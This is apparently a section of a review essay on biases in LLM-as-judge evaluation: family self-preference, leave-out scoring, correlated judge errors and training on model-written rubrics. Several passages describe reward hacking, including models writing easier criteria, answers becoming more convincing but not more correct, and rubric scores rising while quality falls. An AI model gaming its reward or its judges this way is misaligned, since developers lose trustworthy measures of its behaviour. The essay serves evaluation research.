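full-panel score(c) = average of S(j,c) over all rows j

leave-out score(c) = average of S(j,c) over the rows j from outside c's family

Candidate A has a full-panel score of 73 and a leave-out score of 70. The difference is the family's share of the panel times the gap between its own rating and the other judges' average: 1/4 × (82 − 70) = 3. The same 12-point gap would add 4 points in a panel of three judges and 1 point in a panel of twelve.

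When scoring a model, leaving out its whole family is safer than leaving out the model alone. Pombal's team found that GPT-5 also favoured its relative GPT-oss-120B. *Agents-as-Peers* dropped each model's grades for itself but kept any grades from its relatives.

The parts of the patent study have rough counterparts here:

| Patent study | Model evaluation |
|---|---|
| An application's own outcome, within its examiner's grant rate | A candidate's own rating, within its average score |
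| Other applications from the same firm | Judges or authors from the candidate's family |
| The art-unit average that JIVE subtracts | The average that measures a judge's leniency |
| Errors common to all of an examiner's cases | Mistakes common to all families |

This is only an analogy, because an evaluator who averages other judges' ratings is not estimating an effect with an instrumental variable, and nobody assigns authors or judges to candidates at random. The leave-out score removes a candidate's influence on its own result, but the remaining judges can still be biased.

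Leave-out scoring also uses less data. If family A wrote 70 of a test's 100 questions, its leave-out score depends on the other 30, and the random error is 1.8 times as large.

### How much four families favoured themselves

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) fills in such a table for four older families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared all six pairs of answers to each prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge compared its own answers, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

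A candidate scores 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 if the judge's verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped. A candidate's support from a judge is its average score over all these comparisons. Each comparison divides one point between two candidates, so the four entries in a judge's row always add up to 2.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others, along the row, is a simple way to measure bias, but it confuses bias with ability. By this measure, Qwen looks very biased (0.160) and Yi not at all (−0.004). But Qwen also gave the best answers and Yi the worst, so a fair judge from any family would have favored Qwen's answers over Yi's. Across the four families, the row measure has a correlation of 0.95 with ability, which the researchers estimated from wins and losses.

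They separate the two by writing the support from judge j for candidate c as

P(j,c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j,c)

where b(c) is the candidate's general strength and g(j,c) is the extra support it gets from this particular judge. The row comparison for family f equals 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f,f)], so it includes the family's strength. Comparing judges down a column keeps the candidate fixed, and b(f) cancels:

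lift(f) = P(f,f) − average of P(j,f) over the other three judges = 4/3 × g(f,f)

The average in this formula is also the family's leave-out score. The published averages are enough to calculate the full-panel scores and the missing row comparisons:

| Family | Support from own judge | Leave-out score | Lift | Full-panel score | Row comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.563 | 0.160 |
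| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.517 | 0.056 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.480 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.440 | −0.004 |

All four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Leaving that judge out lowers every family's score and changes the gaps between families, but it does not change their order because the gaps are larger than the differences in what the families lose. Llama leads Gemma by 0.050 in the leave-out scores but by only 0.037 in the full panel, so including their own judges reduces Llama's lead by about a quarter.

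Real differences in quality probably don't explain the lifts. In comparisons where two human annotators agreed on a verdict, controlling for that verdict left the family effect about the same, although the annotators agreed only moderately well overall. Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues rightly don't call this the cause, since an unmeasured feature of the text could make it both easier to predict and more appealing.

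The lifts may even be too low. The judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the answers swapped places, and each reversal counts as a tie, which hides any preference. Among the consistent verdicts, the average lift was 0.211 instead of 0.067. But those verdicts come disproportionately from certain judges and easier comparisons, so the true figure is uncertain.

The ranking was more stable than the individual verdicts. In 18.5% of comparisons, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different outcome from the balanced panel of four. Family preference does not explain all of these changes, because judges also differ in other ways. Gemma's judge, used alone, disagreed with the balanced panel 58.3% of the time, mainly because it usually picked whichever answer came first. Removing one family from the balanced panel, which is closer to what a leave-out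 score does, changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

In pairwise comparisons, some bias also remains after leaving out each family's own judge, because a judge that favors its own family must score the others lower. Suppose four equally good families have fair judges, except that Gemma's judge gives Gemma 0.59 and each rival 0.47. In the full panel, Gemma leads by 0.03. Its leave-out score falls to 0.50, but its rivals' leave-out scores still include the 0.47 from Gemma's judge and average 0.49, so Gemma keeps a third of its undeserved lead.

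The solution is to drop every comparison involving the judge's own family, which leaves two of the four judges for each pair. Awuni's team did this and reports that its ability estimates stayed the same to four decimal places. This supports the ranking, though such exact agreement is surprising after removing half the data.

### Losing a lenient judge

Removing a different judge for each candidate means that the candidates no longer face the same panel. This problem arose in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models using 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided by majority vote whether each reply met the criteria in its rubric. Eleven of the candidates came from the judges' developers, including the winner, Muse Spark 1.2. Its developer, Meta, also made Maverick, the most lenient judge.

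With Maverick removed from the panel, Muse Spark 1.2's score fell from 0.884 to 0.815. This drop does not suggest favouritism, because the 14 models with no relative on the panel lost 0.076 on average from the same change. Two judges form a majority only if they agree, so removing any judge lowers scores, and removing the one that approves answers most often lowers them most. For the unrelated models, removing Claude lowered scores by 0.061, and removing Gemini, the strictest judge, lowered them by only 0.023.

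These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking:

| Model | All three judges | Without its own family's judge | Typical loss of unrelated models | Leave-out score plus typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.716 | 0.653 | 0.061 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.689 | 0.670 | 0.023 | 0.693 |

Before any correction, leaving out the judge from each model's own family puts Gemini 3.7 Flash ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but only because the judge removed for Claude was more generous. Adding back the typical loss restores the original order. After this correction, no model's score fell by more than 0.002 when its own family's judge was removed, so the study found no sign of family preference.

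This check covers the judges but not Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which drafted the rubrics. Clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria that the researchers could trace and added many more, but the drafts fixed the dimensions that the rubrics cover, and removing the Gemini judge doesn't change that. Google's models can't be scored only on rubrics that another model drafted, because there are none. Google's models all scored below the median, which at least gives no reason to suspect a large advantage.

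When models write the tests, differences in difficulty can distort these scores just as differences in leniency do when models grade. On the 13 office tasks for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all wrote valid exams, o3 averaged 55.5 and Claude 50.8. When each model's own exams are excluded, o3's average rises to 61.6 and Claude's falls to 49.4. Ideally, the exclusion would have lowered o3's score relative to the others, since o3 had the largest advantage on its own exams. But o3's exams were also by far the hardest, and its rivals' averages still include them.

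### Correcting for leniency without bringing the own cell back

The invented table at the start of this section has the same problem. Its ratings assume that the true qualities of A, B, C and D are 70, 72, 71 and 68. Judge B adds 6 points to every candidate, judge D subtracts 6 from every candidate, and judge A adds 12 to its own. The full panel wrongly ranks A first. The leave-out scores wrongly rank C first, with the other three tied at 70, because leaving out self-ratings removes a generous rating from B's average and a strict one from D's.

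A natural correction is to subtract each judge's average rating before comparing candidates:

adjusted score(c) = average of [S(j,c) − row average(j)] over the judges j outside c's family

If the row average includes the diagonal, a model's rating of itself still affects how it compares with its rivals. A's rating of itself does not appear in A's adjusted score, but it makes up a quarter of judge A's row average, which is subtracted from one of the three ratings behind each rival's score. Every rival's score therefore falls by 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 of A's rating of itself.

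A's own cell has a weight of 1/12 in A's score relative to its rivals, compared with 1/4 in the plain average. The 12 extra points in that cell therefore still give A an advantage of 1 point, down from 3. With K families, the weight falls from 1/K to 1/[K × (K − 1)]. In JIVE, an observation's own value also re-enters through an average, so UJIVE leaves it out of the whole comparison.

The remedy is to estimate leniency from only the off-diagonal cells, where judges score candidates from other families. The four judges' averages there are 70.3, 75.7, 70.0 and 65.0. This introduces a smaller distortion, because judge B never rates candidate B, the best of the four, and so looks slightly stricter than it is. In a 4 by 4 table, this shrinks all the gaps between candidates by exactly one ninth, and multiplying them by 9/8 undoes it. A regression with one effect for each judge and one for each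 candidate, fitted only to the off-diagonal cells, does both steps at once and also works when families have unequal numbers of judges.

The last two rows of this table include a constant that gives them the correct overall average:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 72 | 71 | 68 |
| Full-panel average | 73 | 72 | 71 | 68 |
| Leave-out average | 70 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
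| Leave-out, leniency from whole rows | 70.75 | 71.75 | 70.75 | 67.75 |
| Leave-out, leniency from off-diagonal cells | 70 | 72 | 71 | 68 |

The off-diagonal method turns o3's 12-point lead over Claude on the office exams into a deficit of about 1 point. Thirteen tasks are too few for either figure to be reliable. The results on exams that neither competitor wrote are also inconsistent. Claude beat o3 by 5 points on Gemini's exams, and o3 beat Gemini by 12 on Claude's. Claude should therefore have beaten Gemini by 17 on o3's exams, but the actual margin was 5. The calculation is still a useful warning that the choice of correction can matter more than the bias it is meant to correct.

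Rein and colleagues avoided the problem in their main check by using the 14 unrelated models as a baseline, which contains no own-family cells. In a second check they estimated leniency from the whole table of three judges and 25 candidates. If a single cell in such a table departs from the pattern, the fit absorbs part of the departure and leaves only (1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/25) = 64% of it in the residual. Claude Opus appeared to favour itself by 0.012, so the true figure could be nearer 0.019. That is still much smaller than the departures in some ratings of unrelated models.

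*Silencer* has a related weakness, because it weights each author's test by the test's correlation with an average that includes that test. Seven uncorrelated tests with equal weights and equally spread scores would each have a correlation of 1/√7, or 0.38, with their own average. A test that gains weight also becomes a larger part of the average it is compared with. Questionnaire designers avoid this by comparing each question with the total of the other questions, and the same change would be easy to make here. The change might not matter much in practice, since the method already brought self-bias close to zero.

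### Panels where leaving out changed little

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, asked ten models to imagine alien creatures. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry and locomotion, differed from those of animals on Earth. Four of the ten models came from these three companies. Without the judge from its own company, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from fifth place to fourth and the other three kept their places. (The main text reports that all four kept their places, but the appendix shows Claude's rise.)

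This is weak evidence against family preference, because a model's score can change without changing its rank. GPT-6 Luna was already last and could not drop further. GPT-6 Astra was ninth, more than a point ahead of Luna on a ten-point scale, so a judge from its own family could have raised its score considerably without affecting its rank. Claude's rise is more informative, because its score was close to its neighbours' and it did better without a judge from its own family. The judges also had explicit rules for each feature, such as counting six legs as ordinary because the creature still walks, which leaves less room for favouritism than scoring a general impression of quality.

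In *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), six models tried to rediscover the central idea of a published paper by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. Three judges rated from 1 to 10 how close each model came. Each judge rated models from its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general.

The researchers then measured how much each model's score rose when a list of possible approaches named the right idea. Leaving out the judge from the model's own family changed this gain by at most 0.08 points and did not change the order of the models. But the gain is the difference between two scores from the same judges, so any bonus a judge gives its own family in both conditions cancels. The result would look stable even if that bonus were large.

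The scores are less secure. Gemma's judge rated Gemma about 1.5 points higher than the other two judges did, but it also rated the other models 1.2 points higher. Leaving that judge out of Gemma's score would lower the score by about 0.5, of which only 0.1 reflects family preference. When the list did not name the right idea, Gemma was second with 5.59 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 third with 5.44. A plain leave-out score would therefore put Claude ahead, mostly because Gemma would lose a lenient judge. A score that corrected for leniency would keep Gemma narrowly ahead.

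DistressBench is the most convincing example of a stable ranking. Its researchers ran every model three times and had three new judges, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, regrade the replies from the first run. Meta's models held the first three places under both panels, even though the second panel had no judge from Meta. Scores fell by 0.045 on average, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. Replacing the whole panel keeps the conditions equal for most candidates, but it requires grading everything twice.

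### Mistakes that families share

If judges from three model families all mark the same false claim as correct, a candidate that repeats the claim will still get credit from the other two when its own family's judge is left out. Economists can leave out a whole firm when its applications are related, but if every model family makes the same mistake, an evaluator who leaves out all the affected judges has none left.

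Several recent measurements suggest that families do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

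effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges cannot raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new judges make different errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Judges' errors were surprisingly similar across model families. The correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. GPT-4o's errors correlated more strongly with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59) than with those of GPT-4o mini (0.44). A leave-out score for GPT-4o would therefore drop GPT-4o mini but keep Claude, the more similar judge. Using only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes to 1.9.

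The panel contained only two pairs from the same family, so this comparison is rough. People also often disagree about these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not share. But Kohli found a similar average correlation, 0.44, on a set of paired answers with clearer verdicts. The gap between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger there, 0.11 instead of 0.05.

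*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher figures for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This probably overstates how similarly the models reason, because when an event surprises everyone, all forecasters miss in the same direction, however differently they reasoned. The human range also comes from an older study, whose questions may have been more predictable.

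*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, as do more accurate models. The second finding is more worrying for leave-out scores because evaluators usually want the most capable models as judges. As other families' best models improve, they may become less independent of the candidate.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) shows that shared errors raise some candidates' scores more than others, which can change the ranking. The researchers measured how often two models gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Nine judges then marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without seeing the official answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers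 accounted for each model's true accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

The pattern also held across model families, so leaving out judges from a candidate's own family removes only the most obvious of those that favour it. A candidate that makes common mistakes can still beat an equally good one that makes unusual mistakes, because more of the remaining judges will overlook its errors. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Most of the judges they tested are now old, but this trend gives little reason to expect newer judges' mistakes to be more independent.

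Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing families achieves so little. Suppose two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation r. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p × q + r × √[p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q)]

If each judge has an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both judges are wrong on 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Halving the error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. Choosing a more accurate judge can therefore help more than choosing a less closely related one.

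The researchers tested this on 15 open models from five families using probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an evaluator would learn more by testing a particular pair on claims with known answers than by checking who made the models.

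Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", each must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues used such contradictions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions alone could prove a rate of only 2% to 11%. Most of the remaining errors went undetected because at least one model was consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. When both models do this, their answers are as consistent as they would be if both were right.

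## Training a model on criteria it wrote

In training, unlike in benchmarking, the score determines what the model learns, so a mistake in the criteria affects the model's behaviour as well as its score.

### From rubric to reward

Reinforcement learning with rubrics runs in a loop:

1. The training program picks a prompt, such as a question about storing insulin.
2. A model writes a rubric for it, or the program looks up an existing one.
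3. The model in training writes several answers, often four or eight.
4. A judge checks each answer against the rubric and gives it a score.
5. The program adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The loop then starts again with a slightly different model. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO for the last step, which compares each answer only with the others to the same prompt:

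advantage = (answer's score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Four answers that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 have advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The program makes the model more likely to produce the first answer and less likely to produce the last. The other two don't contribute to the update.

When a model trains on its own criteria, it also does step 2, and sometimes step 4. Developers have a good reason to want this besides avoiding the cost of experts. Once every answer meets a fixed rubric, all the scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. A model that keeps writing new criteria can keep finding differences between its answers.

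### How a fixed bias grows

Suppose a rubric gives 10 undeserved points to answers that end with a list of caveats, and 10% of the model's answers do so. On a benchmark, this raises the model's average score by 1 point. In training, answers with caveats beat otherwise equal answers, so caveats become more common. If each round doubles their odds, the same rubric adds more and more:

| Round | Answers with caveats | Undeserved points in the average score |
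|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 31% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 64% | 6.4 |
| 6 | 88% | 8.8 |
| 8 | 97% | 9.7 |

Even a tiny bias can have this effect under GRPO, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four answers are equally good and two of them have caveats, those two get an advantage of +1 whether the rubric scores them too high by 10 points or by a tenth of a point.

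With a fixed rubric, caveats stop spreading once every answer has them. A model that writes its own rubrics can also add criteria that it already meets, but whether it gains from this depends on what the program rewards. If one rubric applies to all the answers in a group, an easy rubric gives them all full marks, and no answer gains an advantage. If each attempt consists of a rubric and an answer, the attempt with the easiest rubric scores highest. For example, an answer that meets 7 of 10 demanding criteria scores 0.7, but the same answer scores 1.0 on a rubric of 4 criteria that it was bound to meet. Training then makes the model more likely to write the easier rubric, even though the answer is no better.

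### More acceptance without more accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied a simple version of the loop, in which the only criterion was whether an answer was correct. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and used the official answers only to measure accuracy.

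After two rounds, the model accepted 93.8% of its answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6%. Only 20.2% of them were correct, compared with 20.9% before training.

The judge had changed along with the model, so it might simply have become more lenient. Zhou therefore had the original, frozen judge grade answers to 128 of the problems. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. Judges that had played no part in the training were also more easily persuaded. The last two columns of this table are derived from the published figures for one of the three training runs:

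| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Right answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 95% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 75% | 65% |

Excluding judges from the model's own family would have helped only a little. The Llama judge was the least likely to accept wrong answers, but it also began to reject more correct ones. The Gemma judge accepted wrong answers as readily as the Qwen judge. A panel that passed an answer only if the 4B Qwen judge, Gemma and Llama all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou used such a panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 41% to 73%.

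In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the official answers instead. The gap between acceptance and accuracy then changed by less than 1 percentage point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. The inflation therefore came from the self-judged reward rather than the training algorithm.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it got 76% to 88% of the problems right and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. When Gemma 3 12B was the model being trained, acceptance rose significantly in three of five runs. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that a model mostly gets wrong, which are also the tasks where it has the most to learn.

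Zhou also found that the judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the model's, compared with 72% when it was merely told to recompute the solution. The judge's own answers served as a good answer key because it solved 93% of the problems. When a model judges itself, the judge isn't normally so much stronger than the model being judged, and its key may then confirm its own mistakes, as in the tests that Yuan's team studied. In Zhou's programming experiment, answering first helped an 8B judge but slightly hurt a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

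### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Zhou's judges were wrong about the answers. A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. (Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the developer wanted.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using fixed rubrics that the model had not written. The judge was GPT-4o mini, which made many mistakes, in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

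To track the judges' mistakes, the team looked at criteria that the model had only just begun to meet, according to the training judge. The share (by weight) that all three panel members rejected was:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, an increasing share of the apparent progress was error. A better judge kept that share from growing but did not eliminate it.

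The second problem remained even with the better judge. On medical questions, the panel of three models compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

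Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly reward inclusion. About 90% of the weight was on criteria for content an answer should include, and only 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. The answers also grew longer and contained more false claims. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by changing the weights. The panel may also have penalized length itself, though this would not easily explain the loss of factual correctness.

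The model had no influence on these rubrics, so the gap between rubric score and quality cannot be a result of the model writing its own criteria. A model that does write its own criteria could widen the gap by filling the rubric with things it tends to include in its responses. It could also narrow the gap by detecting new faults as they appear, which the following systems are intended to do.

### What the safeguards keep out of the model's reach

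**Gold criteria.** Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, have the model write a rubric and then an answer in the same attempt, which is the arrangement where easy criteria pay. A separate judge scores the answer against this rubric and also against a "gold" rubric from an existing dataset:

reward = 0.3 × gold score + 0.5 × self-written score + 0.2 × format score

The researchers expected the model to write only a few trivial criteria if it had no incentive to write more, so the format score is highest for ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. When they removed this incentive, the average number of criteria on a set of open-ended tasks fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the model's benchmark score on those tasks fell from 50.1 to 45.6. A target number prevents short rubrics, but the model could still meet it by writing ten easy criteria.

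The team also trained a version without the gold rubrics. On instruction-following benchmarks, it scored 57.2, about the same as a version trained only on gold rubrics (56.8) and slightly below the mixture (57.9). But its rubrics had become worse tests. When another judge used them to choose between answers, it was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for rubrics from the untrained model and 74.6% for those from the gold-trained version. Perhaps the self-written criteria helped the model plan its own answer but weren't much use for judging anyone else's. In the mixture, the model can't influence the gold rubrics, the judge or the target number, but more of the reward comes from its own criteria than from the gold ones.

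In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model solves mathematics problems and writes criteria for good reasoning. A criterion counts only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with reaching the correct final answer, across several attempts at the same problem. For example, if four of eight attempts are correct, and three of the correct attempts and one of the incorrect ones meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts. A criterion that all eight attempts meet is discarded. The model earns a reward for the share of its criteria that count, so it gains nothing from writing criteria that every attempt meets.

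The reward for valid criteria seems to work as a safeguard. Rubrics became easier to satisfy during training without it, but became harder to satisfy and correlated more with correct answers when it was included. The 8B model's accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 1 to 3 percentage points higher than with rewards for correct answers alone. The model cannot influence the answer key or the frozen judge. However, the method requires questions with known answers, for which developers need rubrics least.

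*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without reference answers. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers and four rubrics, each a set of new criteria. A frozen copy of the model from before training rejects criteria that are false, unsupported or redundant, and GPT-OSS-120B grades the answers. The model gets a higher reward for criteria that pass the check and distinguish between its answers, and for rubrics whose scores agree with the average of the others. Each answer's reward also depends on a fixed base rubric that the model wrote before training.

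Comparing each set with the others is a leave-one-out method, but all four sets come from the same model, so a bias they share will look like agreement. Freezing the checker and the base rubric stops them from becoming easier as training goes on, but they keep whatever biases the model had at the start, and only the grader comes from another model family.

The frozen checker was still useful. Annotators judged 5% of the criteria that the 8B system kept for 20 medical prompts to be invalid, compared with 39% when the system ran without the checker. A model can evidently catch false or irrelevant criteria for its own later versions. It is harder to catch criteria that are reasonable but favour the model's habits, and the annotators did not check for these.

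*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a different system despite the name, sets a rubric writer against an answer writer. Both are versions of one model with separate add-on weights. The answer writer is rewarded for high scores. The rubric writer is rewarded when the scores are spread out, so it gets no reward for spread if every answer passes. It is also rewarded for varied criteria, for resembling a rubric written in advance, and for criteria that help the answer writer improve its score on that earlier rubric. The earlier rubric and the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, remain outside the model's control.

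The team also tried a version without the earlier rubric. The table shows results for the 4B model, as percentages except for MT-Bench, which has a ten-point scale:

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
| Fixed rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| Adversary with earlier rubric | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 53.9 |
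| Adversary alone | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.6 | 34.5 |

Without the earlier rubric, the model still improved a lot on HealthBench, the benchmark it had trained for, but got worse on the other three. Training with fixed rubrics lowered those scores about as much, so narrow training on medical questions explains the decline as well as the self-written criteria do. The earlier rubric may have protected the model in some way that is not yet clear, but with only one run per condition, the difference could also be due to chance.

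### The case for self-written rewards

The strongest evidence in favour comes from *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its agent, based on Qwen3-4B, solves text-based games by handing subtasks to copies of itself. Before a copy starts, the agent writes weighted criteria for success and can't change them afterwards. The same model later scores the copy's work, and this score is the reward.

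The researchers saw a risk that the rubric writer and the solver could adapt to each other and raise scores without doing better work, so they trained rubric writing separately. They ran the same subtask several times and rewarded the model if its rubric ranked successful attempts above failed ones. A program determined which attempts succeeded in a crafting game, and an outside model did so in a coordination game.

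In the crafting game, the agent completed 74.8% of tasks after training on its own rubrics, and 73.1% when Kimi, a much larger model, wrote and applied the rubrics. That difference could be due to chance, since results varied by more than a percentage point between the three runs. The comparison is also uneven, because the agent had learned from verified outcomes how to write its rubrics and Kimi had not.

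The coordination game provides better evidence. An earlier method, which used the outside judge's verdicts directly as rewards, reached 51.9%. Training on self-written rubrics reached 60.3%, with less than a third as many calls to the judge. (A further reward for splitting tasks well raised this to 65.1%.) But without separate training in rubric writing, training on self-written rubrics reached only 51.1%. So the model benefited from writing its own criteria once it had learned from outside evidence which criteria were good.

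Lyu's team also tried adding a reward for rubrics that spread the scores out, adapted from Ding and colleagues' system. Success in the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. Lyu's team points out that a rubric can rank the attempts in exactly the wrong order and still produce the same spread. Ding's team had found a similar reward helpful, perhaps because its rubric writer also had an earlier rubric to follow.

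*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) goes further by also training the judge, and it uses no rubrics. One model writes difficult tasks, a second solves them, and the judge, a Llama-based model, scores the answers to provide the rewards. To avoid training the judge on its own opinions, the researchers base its training examples on how the answers were produced. They assume that the solver's answer is better than the task writer's, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single step.

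When Claude Opus 4.8 checked these assumptions, it agreed with the first in 88% of comparisons at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with the second in only 21% at the start, but in 70% to 80% later, once the solver was good enough at the subtasks. So in early rounds, the judge learned from many examples that were reversed.

Even so, the 4B model improved in all ten rounds. Its average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, these averages reached 52.7 and 16.4, so most of the gain did not depend on training the judge. However, the model trained with the frozen judge stopped improving after about three rounds. The loop was also less closed than its name suggests, because other researchers had already trained the initial judge on human and AI preferences.

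### Endogenous rewards and independent evaluations

These results are compatible with Zhou's if we distinguish the reward from the final evaluation. Developers can use a biased reward as long as something else tells them whether the model got better. For the final evaluation,

change in score = change in quality + change in the evaluation's error

If the evaluation's errors are unrelated to the reward's errors, a model that learns to exploit the reward gains nothing from the last term, and its score shows only whether quality changed. In Zhou's experiment, for example, the reward was entirely endogenous, but scoring against the official answers showed that the model had learned nothing. An independent evaluation lets the developer notice wasted or harmful training, though it does not prevent it.

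The studies meet this condition to different degrees:

| System | Outside the model's influence in training | Final evaluation | Remaining link to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judged mathematics, Zhou | Nothing | Official answers | None |
| Think-with-Rubrics, Yu and colleagues | Gold rubrics, judge | Instruction-following and open-ended benchmarks | Similar kinds of criteria |
| Reasoning rubrics, Sheng and colleagues | Answer key, judge | Official answers to other questions | None apparent |
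| EvoRubric, Guan and colleagues | Grader | Benchmark criteria with a Claude judge, and people | Rubrics in both |
| EvoRubrics, Ding and colleagues | Earlier rubric, judge | Four benchmarks | Same judge in both |
| Recursive agents, Lyu and colleagues | Verified outcomes | A program that checks the game | None apparent |
| J-Zero, Chu and colleagues | Judge's starting point | 14 benchmarks | Benchmarks decided when to stop |

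The best evidence that a model can learn from criteria it wrote comes from two apparently independent studies with positive results, one on reasoning rubrics and one on recursive agents. In both, the model also learned how to write those criteria from correct answers or verified outcomes. Neither study shows what would happen on tasks where nobody can check the result.

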